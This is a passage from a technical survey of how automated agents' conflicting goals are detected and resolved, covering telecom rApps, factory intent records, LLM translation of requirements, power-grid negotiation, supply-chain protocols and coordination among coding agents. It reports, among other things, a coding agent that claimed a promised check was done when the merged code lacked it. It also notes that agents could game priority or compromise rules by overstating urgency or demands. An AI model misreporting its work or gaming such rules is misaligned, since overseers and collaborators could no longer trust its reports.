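Earlier work concentrated on clashes over capacity. *Intent Negotiation Framework for Intent-Driven Service Management* (Sharma, Bhamare and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a provider that cannot meet a customer's intent uses the current state of its resources to generate one or more alternatives, which the customer then accepts or rejects. This increased the share of intents accepted by up to 38%, with less than 10% extra processing, though some of the gain comes from customers who settled for something other than their first request. The framework, published in *IEEE Communications Magazine*, was an early attempt at a method that would work on different companies' platforms. Later proposals include *The Autonomic Deployment Mechanism of Service Intent in Autonomic Networks* (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2026), a June 2026 draft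 that specifies message formats and a procedure for negotiating over several resources at once.

A counter-offer to a customer does not stop the operator's own programs from interfering with each other. That was the subject of a project that Ericsson, Red Hat, Amazon Web Services and Aira demonstrated in Copenhagen in June 2026. TM Forum's *Conflict management in intent-based networks* lists operators such as Telenor, Vodafone and T-Mobile among its backers. The project is concerned with *rApps*, programs from various suppliers that tune a radio network. TM Forum describes a conflict manager that checks each rApp's proposals before they reach the network. With the energy saver from the example, the process would go roughly like this:

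1. Each program registers which settings it may change, where, and what its changes can affect.
2. The energy saver proposes to put A to sleep from 01:00 to 05:00.
3. The conflict manager works out which cells, customers and service agreements this would affect, and finds that the ambulances would lose capacity.
4. It rejects the proposal, with a code for the reason, the intent that the change would violate and the limits an alternative must respect.
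5. The energy saver proposes 02:00 to 04:30 instead.
6. The conflict manager approves this on condition that A wakes up if the delay on B gets too close to the limit.

The conflict manager also looks for breaches of the operator's rules and for actions that are safe alone but unsafe in a certain order or at a certain time. These checks depend on a record of every active commitment and a model of how changes spread. If the model left out the link between C and B, the conflict manager would approve both the sleep and load-balancing actions.

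According to Red Hat, the demonstration's main scenario has emergency responders in Stockholm sharing a radio network with a broadcaster that wants capacity for live 4K video. The system blocks any change that would compromise the responders' delay target. It can also offer a customer a weaker service that fits alongside existing commitments, as Sharma and colleagues' framework did.

The companies showed that suppliers' programs can exchange proposals and reasons through a common interface. But they chose the scenarios themselves, and neither TM Forum nor Red Hat reports how many conflicts the system missed or how many harmless actions it blocked. The project team says such automation could cut operating costs by more than 30%, all of it from optimisation programs that conflict management would make safe to switch on. Most operators cannot yet test that claim. The project is aimed at Level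 4 on the industry's scale of network autonomy, but Red Hat puts most operators at Level 2 or 3, where people still handle many of the complex tasks.

### Requests in ordinary language

Few customers would write an intent in TM Forum's notation. In the Copenhagen demonstration, a customer used ordinary English to request a connection for 20 robots at a Stockholm address, with a delay below 50 ms. A language model turned the request into a standard order. Other software compared the order with existing commitments, and the model then explained the available options to the customer.

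Hossain and Aljoby are developing a longer process for Hossain's doctorate. A language model first translates a request into a structured policy. A program checks the policy's format and has the model try again if the format is invalid. The system then compares the policy with those already active, tries to resolve any conflicts and refers those it can't resolve to the network's operator. After activation, the system checks whether the network has applied the policy. Hossain and Aljoby have built and tested the main parts of the translation and activation steps on software-controlled networks, but have not yet extended the process to 5G. Their paper gives no measurements.

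The format check can't detect a mistranslated request. If the ambulance service asked for 20 ms and the model wrote 200 ms, the policy would still pass. It would also be less likely to conflict with anything, because a looser limit is easier to meet. Reading the translated intent back to the customer would catch many such errors. Hossain and Aljoby also suggest trying a policy on a small part of the network first, with a way to reverse it. Plain-language goals in factories need similar safeguards.

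### Adjustments that undo one another

Two programs can keep undoing each other's actions even if every action passes its check. Suppose the energy saver puts cell A to sleep whenever cells A and B together carry less than 95 Mbit/s, and a service-quality program wakes A whenever the delay on B exceeds 8 ms. At 02:00 the two cells carry 90 Mbit/s, so the energy saver puts A to sleep. The delay on B rises to 10 ms, so the service-quality program wakes A. The total is still 90 Mbit/s, so the energy saver puts A back to sleep.

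The delay never reaches the ambulances' 20 ms limit, so a conflict manager that checked each action separately would approve them all. But if A spends half of those two and a half hours awake, the operator saves only 12% of its energy instead of 23%, and misses its 20% target. Phones also have to keep switching between cells.

One remedy is to give a single program authority over each setting at any one time, as the Copenhagen project does. This would stop the two programs from overriding each other's changes to A's power, but it would not stop the load balancer, which changes a setting on C. Another remedy is to require a minimum time between changes, like the limits that steadied the traffic lights in Lesser and Corkill's account. A third is to raise the delay threshold to 15 ms, so that the energy saver's normal effect no longer triggers a response. All three remedies slow the network's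 reaction to a real emergency unless urgent changes are exempt. Hossain and Aljoby list how to prevent such instability as an open question.

### Who decides what matters most

When intents truly conflict, as they do once the ambulances need 50 Mbit/s, the operator's priorities usually decide the outcome. The 2024 proposal to 3GPP includes an optional priority for each intent and a pre-emption setting that would let one intent displace another. The first phase of the Copenhagen project used a fixed hierarchy, which is predictable but can be wasteful. In the second phase, the system weighs the business value of each option within limits the operator sets in advance.

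Business value is a reasonable guide for choosing between two energy-saving plans, but it is less suitable for choosing between a broadcaster that pays well and an ambulance service that doesn't. The protection of emergency services therefore depends on the fixed limits. TM Forum described an earlier project that proposed voting and negotiation among the programs involved. Neither method would necessarily give customers a say, because the operator may own all the programs.

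Customers would have more influence if they could supply formulas for the relative importance of their targets, and a handler could use these to find a compromise that requires each customer to give up little. But a customer that expects the handler to compare its formula with a rival's has a reason to exaggerate how much its targets matter. An operator could discourage this by charging more for stricter targets, although a public service on a tight budget might then understate what it needs.

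## Factories, power grids and supply chains: goals checked before action

Telecom companies already have a formal vocabulary for their intents. Researchers are trying out similar checks in factories, power grids and supply chains, and their systems differ in how much an agent must disclose. In the factory system, an agent registers its whole goal. In the power-grid system, it reveals the settings it wants but keeps its reasons private. In the Ripple Effect Protocol, it tells its neighbours both its choice and how that choice would change if conditions changed.

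### A hot batch and a cap on power

A plant manager may want to finish an order quickly while keeping energy use below a limit, but the machines receive these goals only as a list of settings. Markaj and colleagues call this "lost intent" because nobody can query the running system to find out what the settings were for. Their Intention Abstraction Layer keeps each goal on record while the plant runs. This should help engineers find unnoticed conflicts before they cause damage and remove outdated goals.

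In their example, a production scheduler wants to run a high-temperature batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that draws about 92% of peak load. An energy manager wants the total load to stay below 80% of peak from 13:00 to 17:00. Both are programs, and each states its goal in a sentence. The four-part records might look like this (the strategies are invented):

| Part | Production scheduler | Energy manager |
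|---|---|---|
| Goal | Complete a high-temperature batch | Limit the plant's load |
| Abstract solution (a strategy in general terms) | Process it in one continuous run | Move demand out of the busy period |
| Requirement | About 92% of peak load | Total load below 80% of peak |
| Context | 14:00–16:00 | 13:00–17:00 |

The system handles them as follows:

1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, translates each sentence into a record. It has to choose its terms from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that engineers extend once with the plant's own terms.
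2. Ordinary Python code compares each new record with all the active ones. It looks for a shared resource, overlapping times and incompatible requirements.
3. The two time windows overlap from 14:00 to 16:00, when 92% exceeds the cap by 12 percentage points. The code grades the conflict as severe because of the size of this excess.
4. The system explains the conflict in plain language and suggests delaying the batch until 17:00 or reducing its demand.

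A person or the agent that owns the goal then accepts or rejects the suggestion. The system never controls the machines. The language model only translates, so the same two records always produce the same verdict.

The evidence so far comes from one scenario on a simulated plant. The load exceeded the cap without the warning and stayed below it after the delay, as one could predict with simple arithmetic. The test contained only one conflict, so it can't show how often conflicts would be missed or false alarms raised.

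The 12-point margin is also the difference between the batch's own demand and a cap on the whole plant. A batch that drew 70% would be under the cap by itself, but the plant would exceed the cap if other machines were using 15%. The system therefore needs a forecast of demand from everything else on the supply. The simulation provided one, but engineers at a real plant would have to build their own.

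Markaj and colleagues have not yet connected the system to real controllers or given it a way to verify agents' identities. They also have to handle simultaneous registrations, because two agents that register at the same moment could each pass a check against the old list. Drone services avoid this problem with version numbers.

### Translations that look right

The Python code can compare only what the language model has written down. Ye and Yin (2026), in *Feedback Makes Perfect*, give an example in which a user wanted a blackout blind to remain closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote a formula that would be true if the blind was closed at any moment in those five minutes. In Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for thresholds and time windows, the two meanings differ by one letter. **G** means "throughout" and **F** means "at some point". The same slip could affect the energy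 manager's cap:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[13,17]}(\text{load}<80\%) \qquad\qquad \mathbf{F}_{[13,17]}(\text{load}<80\%)$$

The formula on the left is the cap. The one on the right is true if the load is below 80% at 13:30, whatever happens later, so it doesn't conflict with a batch that starts at 14:00. The check would pass, and the plant would exceed its limit for two hours.

Checking the format catches few such mistakes. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) lists the errors in a set of failed translations. The model left out part of the requirement 32 times, and 23 times it wrote a formula that could be true when the requirement was broken. It broke the rules of the formal language only twice.

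Translation accuracy varies widely between studies, which use different models and tasks. In *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o correctly translated 49 of 112 requirements from aerospace systems. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review, cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning, though it gives most of its main findings the lowest certainty rating.

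*Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) reports much better results. Six models from 2025 each correctly translated 92% to 96% of 90 goals, many of which were for testing video games. The task was narrower, because each model received the permitted terms and a list of objects and had to write only the goal.

Half of those 90 goals could not be expressed in the permitted terms, so the models should have refused them. Each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of them. An earlier version of the instructions, which gave no examples of why a goal might be inexpressible, produced many more such errors. The Intention Abstraction Layer could have the same problem, since its model also has to use a fixed vocabulary. If a plant's ontology covered electrical load but not noise, the model might turn a request to keep the plant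 quiet at night into a limit on load.

### Reading the goal back to the operator

Markaj and colleagues suggest having the operator confirm each translation, even when the system finds no conflict. They have not built this step, but Ye and Yin tested something similar. After a model writes a formula, their system restates it in plain language so the user doesn't have to read the formula itself. The user either accepts the restatement or explains what is wrong so the model can try again, for up to ten rounds.

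A test of this approach used 500 requirements for cars, factory vehicles, drones and smart homes. The two most accurate models got about 89% right at the first attempt and 99.2% after corrections. One of these models reached 89.9% when the corrections indicated only that its answer was wrong, and 99.5% when they included the reason. The smallest model improved only from 6.8% to 7.8% because it could not use the corrections.

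A language model played the user in those tests. In a separate study, people worked through 40 requirements with each of seven models. With the four strongest, they accepted a formula in 92.5% to 100% of sessions. An accepted formula can still be wrong, but experts who audited 634 formulas that the system had accepted found only 5 wrong.

The restatement has to describe the formula, because a model that has seen the original request might repeat it and hide an error in the formula. *claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) prevents this by giving the formal text to a model that never sees the request. A second model then judges whether the restatement and the request mean the same thing. This check needs no operator, but it can't detect anything missing from the request itself.

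Asking questions before the translation might fill such gaps. *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 189 programming tasks. The best arrangement, in which one model asked up to ten questions and another wrote the specification, raised the share of correct results from 59.3% to 65.6%. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it solved fewer tasks than it did without asking. The answers came from a simulated developer who could see the correct specification, so answers from busy operators might be less helpful.

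A plant could also record whether anyone has confirmed a translated value. In *Intent Semantics*, Dorn, Auer and Barth propose eight labels for values in industrial data, including "generated" for a value that nobody has checked and "actual" for one that someone has verified against reality. Rules restrict how labels can change, so that a default from a template can't overwrite a verified value. They designed the labels for facts about equipment, but a translated cap could carry a similar label until the energy manager's owner approved it.

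### Bargaining over generators and batteries

Competing companies may be unwilling to register their goals at all. Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, designed agents that can settle a conflict without disclosing theirs. In their simulation, two programs control the same generators and batteries on a local power grid. One tries to reduce costs, and the other tries to save diesel and battery charge for emergencies. A language-model agent represents each program. The test covers the 19th hour of the day, when the agents disagree about both the generators and the batteries:

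| | Diesel generators | Batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Cost agent's first proposal | 600 kW | Discharge at 337.5 kW |
| Resilience agent's first proposal | 0 kW | Charge at 337.5 kW |
| Midpoint | 300 kW | Idle |

Each agent first uses a software tool to calculate its ideal settings. After seeing the other side's proposal or a suggested compromise, it chooses how flexible to be, and a second tool calculates its next proposal. Its reply contains private reasoning and a public part with its message and settings. The formula for its goal stays private, but the public part can still reveal something about that goal. In a sample exchange, the cost agent objected that less diesel and no battery power would raise its costs significantly. Some mediators between buying and selling agents similarly keep price limits secret.

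The researchers compared three ways of reaching a decision:

- **Bilateral negotiation:** the agents exchange proposals directly.
- **Mediation:** another language model collects the proposals and suggests compromises.
- **A fixed procedure:** a program calculates each compromise with a formula.

The fixed procedure takes a weighted average of the proposals. If $x_{i,k}$ is agent $i$'s proposal in round $k$, the compromise $c_k$ and the weights $w_{i,k}$ are

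$$c_k=\frac{\sum_i w_{i,k}\,x_{i,k}}{\sum_i w_{i,k}}, \qquad w_{i,k}=\frac{\text{distance from } x_{i,0} \text{ to } c_{k-1}}{\text{distance from } x_{i,k} \text{ to } c_{k-1}}$$

All the weights are 1 in the first round. After that, an agent gains weight by moving from its first proposal towards the latest compromise.

To simplify the numbers, suppose that the cost agent first proposed discharging the batteries at 300 kW and the resilience agent proposed charging them at 300 kW. The cost agent then halves its diesel request to 300 kW but keeps its battery request, while the resilience agent changes nothing. The cost agent's distance from the original midpoint falls from 424 kW to 300 kW, so its weight rises to 1.41. The new compromise has 176 kW of diesel power instead of 300 kW, and the batteries discharge at 51 kW instead of standing idle. By requesting less diesel power, the cost agent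 gains battery power, which matters more to it.

The researchers ran 20 trials and scored each program's outcome from 0 (its worst) to 1 (its best):

| Method | Cost program | Resilience program |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bilateral negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediation | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

All three methods improved on the midpoint for both programs, though mediation hardly helped the cost program. They typically led to very little diesel use and a modest discharge from the batteries.

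Bilateral negotiation also came closest to the point where neither program could do better without hurting the other, but its results varied most between trials. Poudel and colleagues conclude that more structured methods are more consistent and fairer. They judge fairness trial by trial. The averages don't show the gain in fairness, since mediation has the widest average gap between the two programs, but lopsided results that favour different sides can cancel out in an average.

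In the runs described in detail, the agents agreed after 5 rounds of direct negotiation and after 9 rounds of mediation. With the fixed procedure, they had not agreed after 10. The resilience agent became less and less flexible because it refused to let the batteries switch from charging to discharging. The program then imposed its last weighted average. A firm that would do well under that average therefore has little reason to agree sooner.

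The formula also gives agents a reason to exaggerate. An agent that opened with an extreme demand and then retreated to what it really wanted would look flexible and gain weight, much as Zlotkin and Rosenschein's postmen gained from inventing letters. The test could not reveal this problem because its instructions told agents to open with their true ideal settings. In addition, the same team wrote both agents, and every trial covered the same hour.

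### Sharing how a choice would change

A proposal reveals little about what an agent would do in other circumstances. If a shop doubles its order, its supplier can't tell whether demand has risen for good or only for a week. In the Ripple Effect Protocol (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the shop would also send a *sensitivity*, a short statement of how its decision would change if conditions changed. In the paper's example, an agent orders 120 units and adds that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, or 5 fewer if its supplier's capacity improved.

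Each round has up to four steps:

1. An agent receives its neighbours' decisions and sensitivities.
2. It makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity.
3. The protocol combines the neighbours' sensitivities and adjusts the figures that guide the agent's next decision, such as a target stock level.
4. If the whole group needs one answer, the protocol takes the median of the agents' figures.

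With numerical sensitivities, the third step is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ is the current figure, $g_t$ is the combined signal and $\eta$ is the size of the step. Suppose that some friends are choosing a cinema ticket, and the price under discussion is $12. One agent's three neighbours report that each extra dollar would lower their satisfaction by 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 points, an average of 0.5. With a step size of 2, the agent's figure falls by $1 to $11. If two other agents reach $10 and $18, the group adopts the median, $11, so one extreme figure has little influence. Sensitivities can also be sentences, such as "price matters more than timing", which a language model turns into an adjustment.

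The researchers compared the protocol with agents that shared their decisions and explained their reasons freely. All the agents used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024.

| Test | Decisions and reasons only | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Beer Game: total cost | $7,300 | $4,251 (41.8% lower) |
| Beer Game: rounds to settle after a jump in demand | More than 10 | 3–4 |
| Fishbanks: sustainability index | Baseline | 25.2% higher |
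| Fishbanks: health of the fish population | Baseline | 28.9% higher |
| Cinema outing: highest level of agreement | 35% | 70–75% |

In the Beer Game, a classic exercise in supply management, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and manufacturer each see only their own stock and their neighbour's orders. Small changes in customer demand tend to become large swings further up the chain. In this version of the game, customer demand doubled in the fourth round. Sensitivities written as sentences led to lower costs ($4,251) than numerical ones ($4,680).

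In Fishbanks, 12 companies fish the same waters for eight seasons. Those that used the protocol kept the sustainability index above a critical level for two seasons longer and avoided the 2.5% loss that the others made. But they only delayed the collapse of the fish stock. The paper's summary gives an improvement of 41–100% across the three tests, but the paper reports gains of only 16–29% for Fishbanks.

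The cinema test had 20 agents, each communicating only with its neighbours. It is unclear how much of the gain came from sensitivities. The paper describes the same consensus rule for both groups, but also reports that the baseline agents had no mechanism for aligning the whole network. If the baseline did lack one, a shared proposal that every agent adjusted might have helped even without sensitivities.

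Each of Chopra and colleagues' results comes from only three to five trials. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) ran the Beer Game 30 times with each of several newer models and found that identical runs differed widely, with a standard deviation of 45% of the average cost for GPT-5 mini. If Chopra and colleagues' runs varied as much, an average of five trials would have a standard error of about 20% of the average cost. Chance could then easily explain the 9% advantage of sentences over numbers, but would be less likely to explain the 42% saving.

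Simpler changes can also cut costs. Long and colleagues reduced them by 70% by replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini. Telling every agent the current customer demand reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. A longer history with an analysis of how much demand varied helped GPT-4o mini even more, but more advanced models did worse with it than with the current figure alone. Chopra and colleagues did not compare sharing sensitivities with this simpler kind of sharing, so it is unclear whether sensitivities would help a newer model.

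The protocol assumes that agents cooperate and report honestly. This assumption is hardest to justify in Fishbanks, where a company could announce that it will limit its fleet if the others do, wait for them to limit theirs, and then send out every boat.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Someone could expose that company by comparing its boats' movements with its announcement. Markaj and colleagues plan a similar check, which they call the backward direction, for factories. Their system would infer an agent's goal from its actions and compare it with the goal on record. This step, which they have not built, would also let the system watch machines whose software never registers a goal.

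Researchers have studied the inference itself as *goal recognition*. One established method lists the actions that each possible goal requires, called landmarks, and scores a goal $G$ by the share already observed:

$$\text{score}(G)=\frac{\text{landmarks of } G \text{ observed so far}}{\text{all landmarks of } G}$$

Suppose a factory agent declares that it will clean an oven, which requires heating and venting the oven. Baking a batch requires heating, loading and sealing the oven. After the agent heats the oven, it has completed 1/2 of the steps for cleaning and 1/3 of the steps for baking, which fits the declaration. Once it loads the oven, baking rises to 2/3 while cleaning stays at 1/2, so its actions no longer fit the declaration.

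Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, compared this method with language models on standard planning problems. An answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those that the method or model ranked highest:

| | 10% of actions observed | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 45% | 69% | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 77% | 97% |
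| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 45% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 36% | 45% |

GPT-OSS's early lead is partly due to naming several possible goals at once. With 10% of the actions visible, it named an average of 4.9 goals per problem, while the landmark method named 1.3. GPT-4o's accuracy barely improved as it saw more actions.

The highest scores came after the agent had finished, which would help hold it to account but would be too late to stop it. The tests also assumed accurate observations and a known list of possible goals. If a factory agent pursued an unlisted goal, the system could only choose a listed one, which might be the goal the agent had declared.

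## Coding agents that announce their edits in advance

A program that infers an agent's goal from its actions has to wait for those actions. In software, it might have to wait until two agents have each rewritten the same file. Coding agents could instead announce what they are about to change. Their work often overlaps in time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) cites a count of 33,596 agent pull requests, which are sets of changes proposed for merging into a project. In 79% of cases, another agent pull request was open at the same time.

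### What agent cards leave out

The best-known format for describing an agent is the agent card of A2A (Agent2Agent), a protocol agents use to hand tasks to each other. The card lists the agent's name, provider, address, skills and login requirements. When Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, more than 100 companies supported it, though this is the number of backers, not of agents in use.

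In *Agent Definition Language (ADL)*, Nederveld (2026) proposes a fuller description of an agent. An ADL document must give the agent's name, purpose and version and classify the data it handles. It may also list tools, permissions and security requirements. In one example, an agent called Invoice Processor has the description "Processes and routes invoices." ADL is one person's submission to the IETF, and the March 2026 version was valid only until 19 September.

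Both formats describe what an agent can do, and ADL also describes what it is allowed to do. Neither has a standard field for the agent's current goal or that goal's urgency. Invoice Processor has the same passport whether it is paying a supplier or idle. ADL permits extensions, so a developer could add a field for the goal, but other programs may ignore it. Nederveld also keeps operational details out of the passport so that a change of staff, for example, does not require a new one, and a coding agent's current goal may change several times an hour.

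A2A messages can carry a request or an offer from a buyer to a seller. But Qian and colleagues argue that A2A assumes a single party delegates the work and settles anything unclear. When two engineers' agents edit the same code, there is no such party. Qian and colleagues published the MPAC protocol in April 2026 for this situation.

### A security fix and a refactoring

In their main example, two engineers called Alice and Bob each have an agent, and both agents can edit a small web application. The researchers planted several faults in it and let each agent choose what to work on. The announcements might look like this (the priorities and lifetimes are invented):

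| Part | Alice's agent | Bob's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Fix a fault in how login tokens expire | Remove duplicated login code |
| Scope | `auth.py`, `auth_middleware.py` | `auth.py`, `auth_middleware.py`, `models.py` |
| Priority | High | Normal |
| Lifetime | 10 minutes | 20 minutes |

The run then goes as follows:

1. **Detection.** The coordinator compares the two lists of files and finds two in common.
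2. **Report.** It sends both agents a conflict report, which identifies them and classifies the clash as an overlap of medium severity.
3. **Positions.** An agent can answer that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it, and can give reasons. Alice's agent argues that a security hole cannot wait. Bob's agent agrees to go second.
4. **Commit.** Alice's agent submits its fix with fingerprints of both files, before and after the change.
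5. **Rejection.** Bob's agent submits its refactoring with fingerprints from before the fix. The coordinator rejects the submission as stale.
6. **Retry.** Bob's agent fetches the new files, redoes the refactoring on top of them and submits it again.

The fingerprints serve the same purpose as the version numbers in the drone operators' directory. They were necessary even though the agents had agreed on an order, because Bob's agent went second but still worked from the old code. Matching fingerprints do not show that the redone refactoring leaves the security fix intact.

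The agents agreed easily, perhaps because both ran on Claude and most engineers would also fix a security hole before tidying code. A conflict between two urgent fixes would have been a harder test. Each agent also sets its own priority, so an agent could try to go first by marking everything urgent.

### Disputes and frozen files

If both agents dispute the report, either can escalate it to an arbiter. In another of the researchers' demonstrations, a third Claude agent acted as arbiter and issued a binding decision. The coordinator checks that whoever decides is entitled to do so. Before escalation, the owners of the announcements or an arbiter can decide, but afterwards only an arbiter or whoever received the escalation can. An agent that appoints itself arbiter when it joins gets an ordinary role instead.

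When nobody decides within a set time, the coordinator freezes the contested files. It rejects every change to them and any new announcement that covers only frozen files. It accepts an announcement that covers both frozen and unfrozen files, but issues a warning. The coordinator checks which file a change would touch, so an agent cannot avoid the freeze by omitting the reference to its announcement.

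A freeze prevents further damage and gives both sides a reason to settle, but the delay does not harm them equally. While `auth.py` is frozen, the application still has its security hole, whereas the duplicated code does no immediate harm. Bob's agent could therefore hold out for longer.

### Changing or taking over an announcement

Plans change once an agent has read the code. MPAC allows for this in several ways:

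| Event | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|
| Bob's agent adds `api.py` to its scope | Checks for conflicts again |
| Bob's agent withdraws its announcement | Rejects any of its changes that are still pending |
| Bob's agent replaces its plan with a new one | Marks the old announcement as superseded |
| The lifetime runs out | Marks the announcement as expired |
| Bob's agent crashes | Suspends the announcement, which another agent may take over with approval |

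The coordinator relies on a regular signal from every agent to detect crashes. The researchers tested a takeover by making one agent stop responding, and a surviving agent claimed the first agent's work.

How early a conflict is discovered depends on the settings. In the stricter of two modes, an agent proposes a change and waits for the coordinator's permission. In the other, it makes the change and then reports it, so someone may have to undo a conflicting edit. Announcements are required under the stricter set of rules but only recommended under the basic one.

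Everything also goes through one coordinator, and if it fails, the agents must stop making changes until it recovers. Qian and colleagues assume that the coordinator is honest and say that their design only partly handles a participant who lies about the state of the files. Rival companies would have to agree on who runs the coordinator before they could use it together.

### What the timing test measured

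Qian and colleagues also had three Claude agents review a pull request that affected three connected parts of a program. They ran the task once with MPAC and once without:

| | Without MPAC | With MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 131.76 s | 27.38 s |
| Waiting for the model's answers, all agents together | 63.11 s | 57.13 s |
| Coordination overhead, all agents together | 68.65 s | 3.02 s |

Without MPAC, each agent waited for the previous one to finish, a person relayed questions between them, and the agents discovered conflicts only after the work was done. With MPAC, the agents announced their plans and worked at the same time, so the test cannot separate the effect of announcing plans from the effect of working in parallel.

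Parallel work seems to matter a good deal. Agents that take turns would need about 63 seconds for the model's answers alone, while three agents that split the same work equally and ran in parallel would need 21. Much of the overhead was also time spent waiting for a turn, which any parallel arrangement would remove. To isolate the value of announcements, the researchers would have needed a third run in which agents worked in parallel without announcements and resolved conflicts at the end. The researchers ran each condition only once, so ordinary variation in the model's speed could also account for a few seconds of the difference.

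### Two agents do worse than one

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work in parallel and coordinate only by sending each other messages in plain language. The benchmark has 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same version of a library. Each agent works on its own copy and is given only its own feature's description. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run the tests for both features. For comparison, they also have a single agent build both features.

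| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 |

With GPT-5, a pair of agents solved 42% fewer tasks than one agent alone. On 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced colliding edits. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs succeeded on 20.4% of tasks when they could talk and 13.9% when they couldn't. After automatic tools had cleaned up simple collisions, the figure was 27.9% either way, so talking had mainly prevented collisions that a tool could repair.

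When an agent's first message contained a plan, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The difference held at nearly every level of difficulty. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned more line numbers and file paths. This is a correlation, so the agents that planned early may have been doing better anyway, but the result fits the idea behind MPAC.

Many pairs failed after exchanging plans. The researchers read through 50 failed runs to find out why:

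- In 42%, one agent had explained what it was doing and the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code had no such check.
- In 26%, the agents failed to share information or left questions unanswered.

These are shares of a small set of failures, so they don't measure how often agents break promises in general. They do suggest that better announcements would solve only part of the problem. MPAC's coordinator compares scopes itself, so it can catch an overlap even if an agent skimmed a message. But it has no comparable way to check whether an agent has kept a promise about what its code will do.

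### How newer models compare

Success rates have risen since then. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report results for GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark in *Relic*. They also checked the tasks and found 183 with faulty or ambiguous requirements. In one, a setting was named `compress` in the description but `compression` in the hidden tests.

| Arrangement, all with GPT-5.5 | All 652 tasks | The 469 sound tasks |
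|---|---|---|
| One agent builds both features | 55.5% | 66.3% |
| Two equal partners who share code through Git | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| A team with a lead agent | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Equal partners now lose only about 9% of the tasks that one agent can solve, but unlike the earlier pairs, they could also exchange code. The penalty is still large for Claude Opus 4.6. On 47 of the sound tasks, a single agent solved 26 and two equal partners solved 13.

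Sharing code creates another problem. CooperBench (2026) reports that 32% of the partners' submissions were identical because both agents had copied each other's work until only one feature was left. A lead agent avoids this by combining the pieces, but most of the team's remaining failures occurred because the lead combined them badly.

Agents that work in sequence avoid simultaneous edits. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) describes a team in which each agent builds on the previous one's finished work. In one set of runs, the team succeeded 50% of the time, against 30% for a single agent. Teams may also help weaker models more than stronger ones. In *TeamBench* (2026), which gives each agent a separate role, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 percentage points from working as a team, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 gained 2.

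Lead agents and fixed sequences need someone with the authority to impose them, which is easy to arrange inside one company. Alice and Bob would first have to agree on a lead or an order, so the results for equal partners are closest to their situation.

### Holding agents to their announcements

An agent may announce edits to two files and then try to edit a third. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes software that blocks the unannounced edit. Agents make all their edits through this software, which compares each edit with the agent's latest announcement.

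An announcement that is too narrow makes the software block legitimate edits, while one that is too wide holds up other agents, as an oversized flight corridor does. Nikolaev therefore has agents list the files they will change separately from those they might need to change. A file that an agent might need stays available to others. When the agent first tries to edit it, the software checks the wider claim against all current announcements and allows the edit only if nothing conflicts.

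A trial on six CooperBench pairs showed that the mechanism runs, but little more:

| Arrangement | Pairs that succeeded | Pairs made to take turns |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| All possible files reserved at the start | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| Possible files claimed when needed | 3 of 6 | 3 |
| Always take turns | 4 of 6 | 6 |

Two of the arrangements made every pair take turns, yet one succeeded six times and the other four. With so few pairs, chance could explain much of the differences in the table, and Nikolaev does not use them to compare the arrangements.

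Du and colleagues offer stronger evidence that enforcement helps. In their system, Relic, agents propose working rules after repeated problems, such as a rule that a reviewer must compare any changed interface with its written specification. Once they adopt a rule, the software assigns the duty and can block a merge until it is done. The researchers then gave rules from earlier work to new agents on new projects. Agents without the rules passed 25.4% of the tests, agents that could read them passed 34.6%, and agents whose software also enforced them passed 41.2%. The gain from enforcement is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 15.6 percentage points, but a separate experiment had a result in the same direction.

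Relic also solved 79.1% of the sound CooperBench tasks, more than the GPT-5.5 team with a lead. That comparison is weaker because Relic used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its own developers decided which tasks to exclude. Before any exclusions, the two were almost level on the 616 tasks that had a result for Relic, at 63.0% and 63.5%. On the 47 tasks above, Relic solved 28, two more than a single agent using the same model.

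### Shared files and incompatible purposes

Comparing lists of files is quick and exact, but it is a poor way to tell whether two changes are compatible, because changes to the same file can be compatible and changes to different files can conflict.

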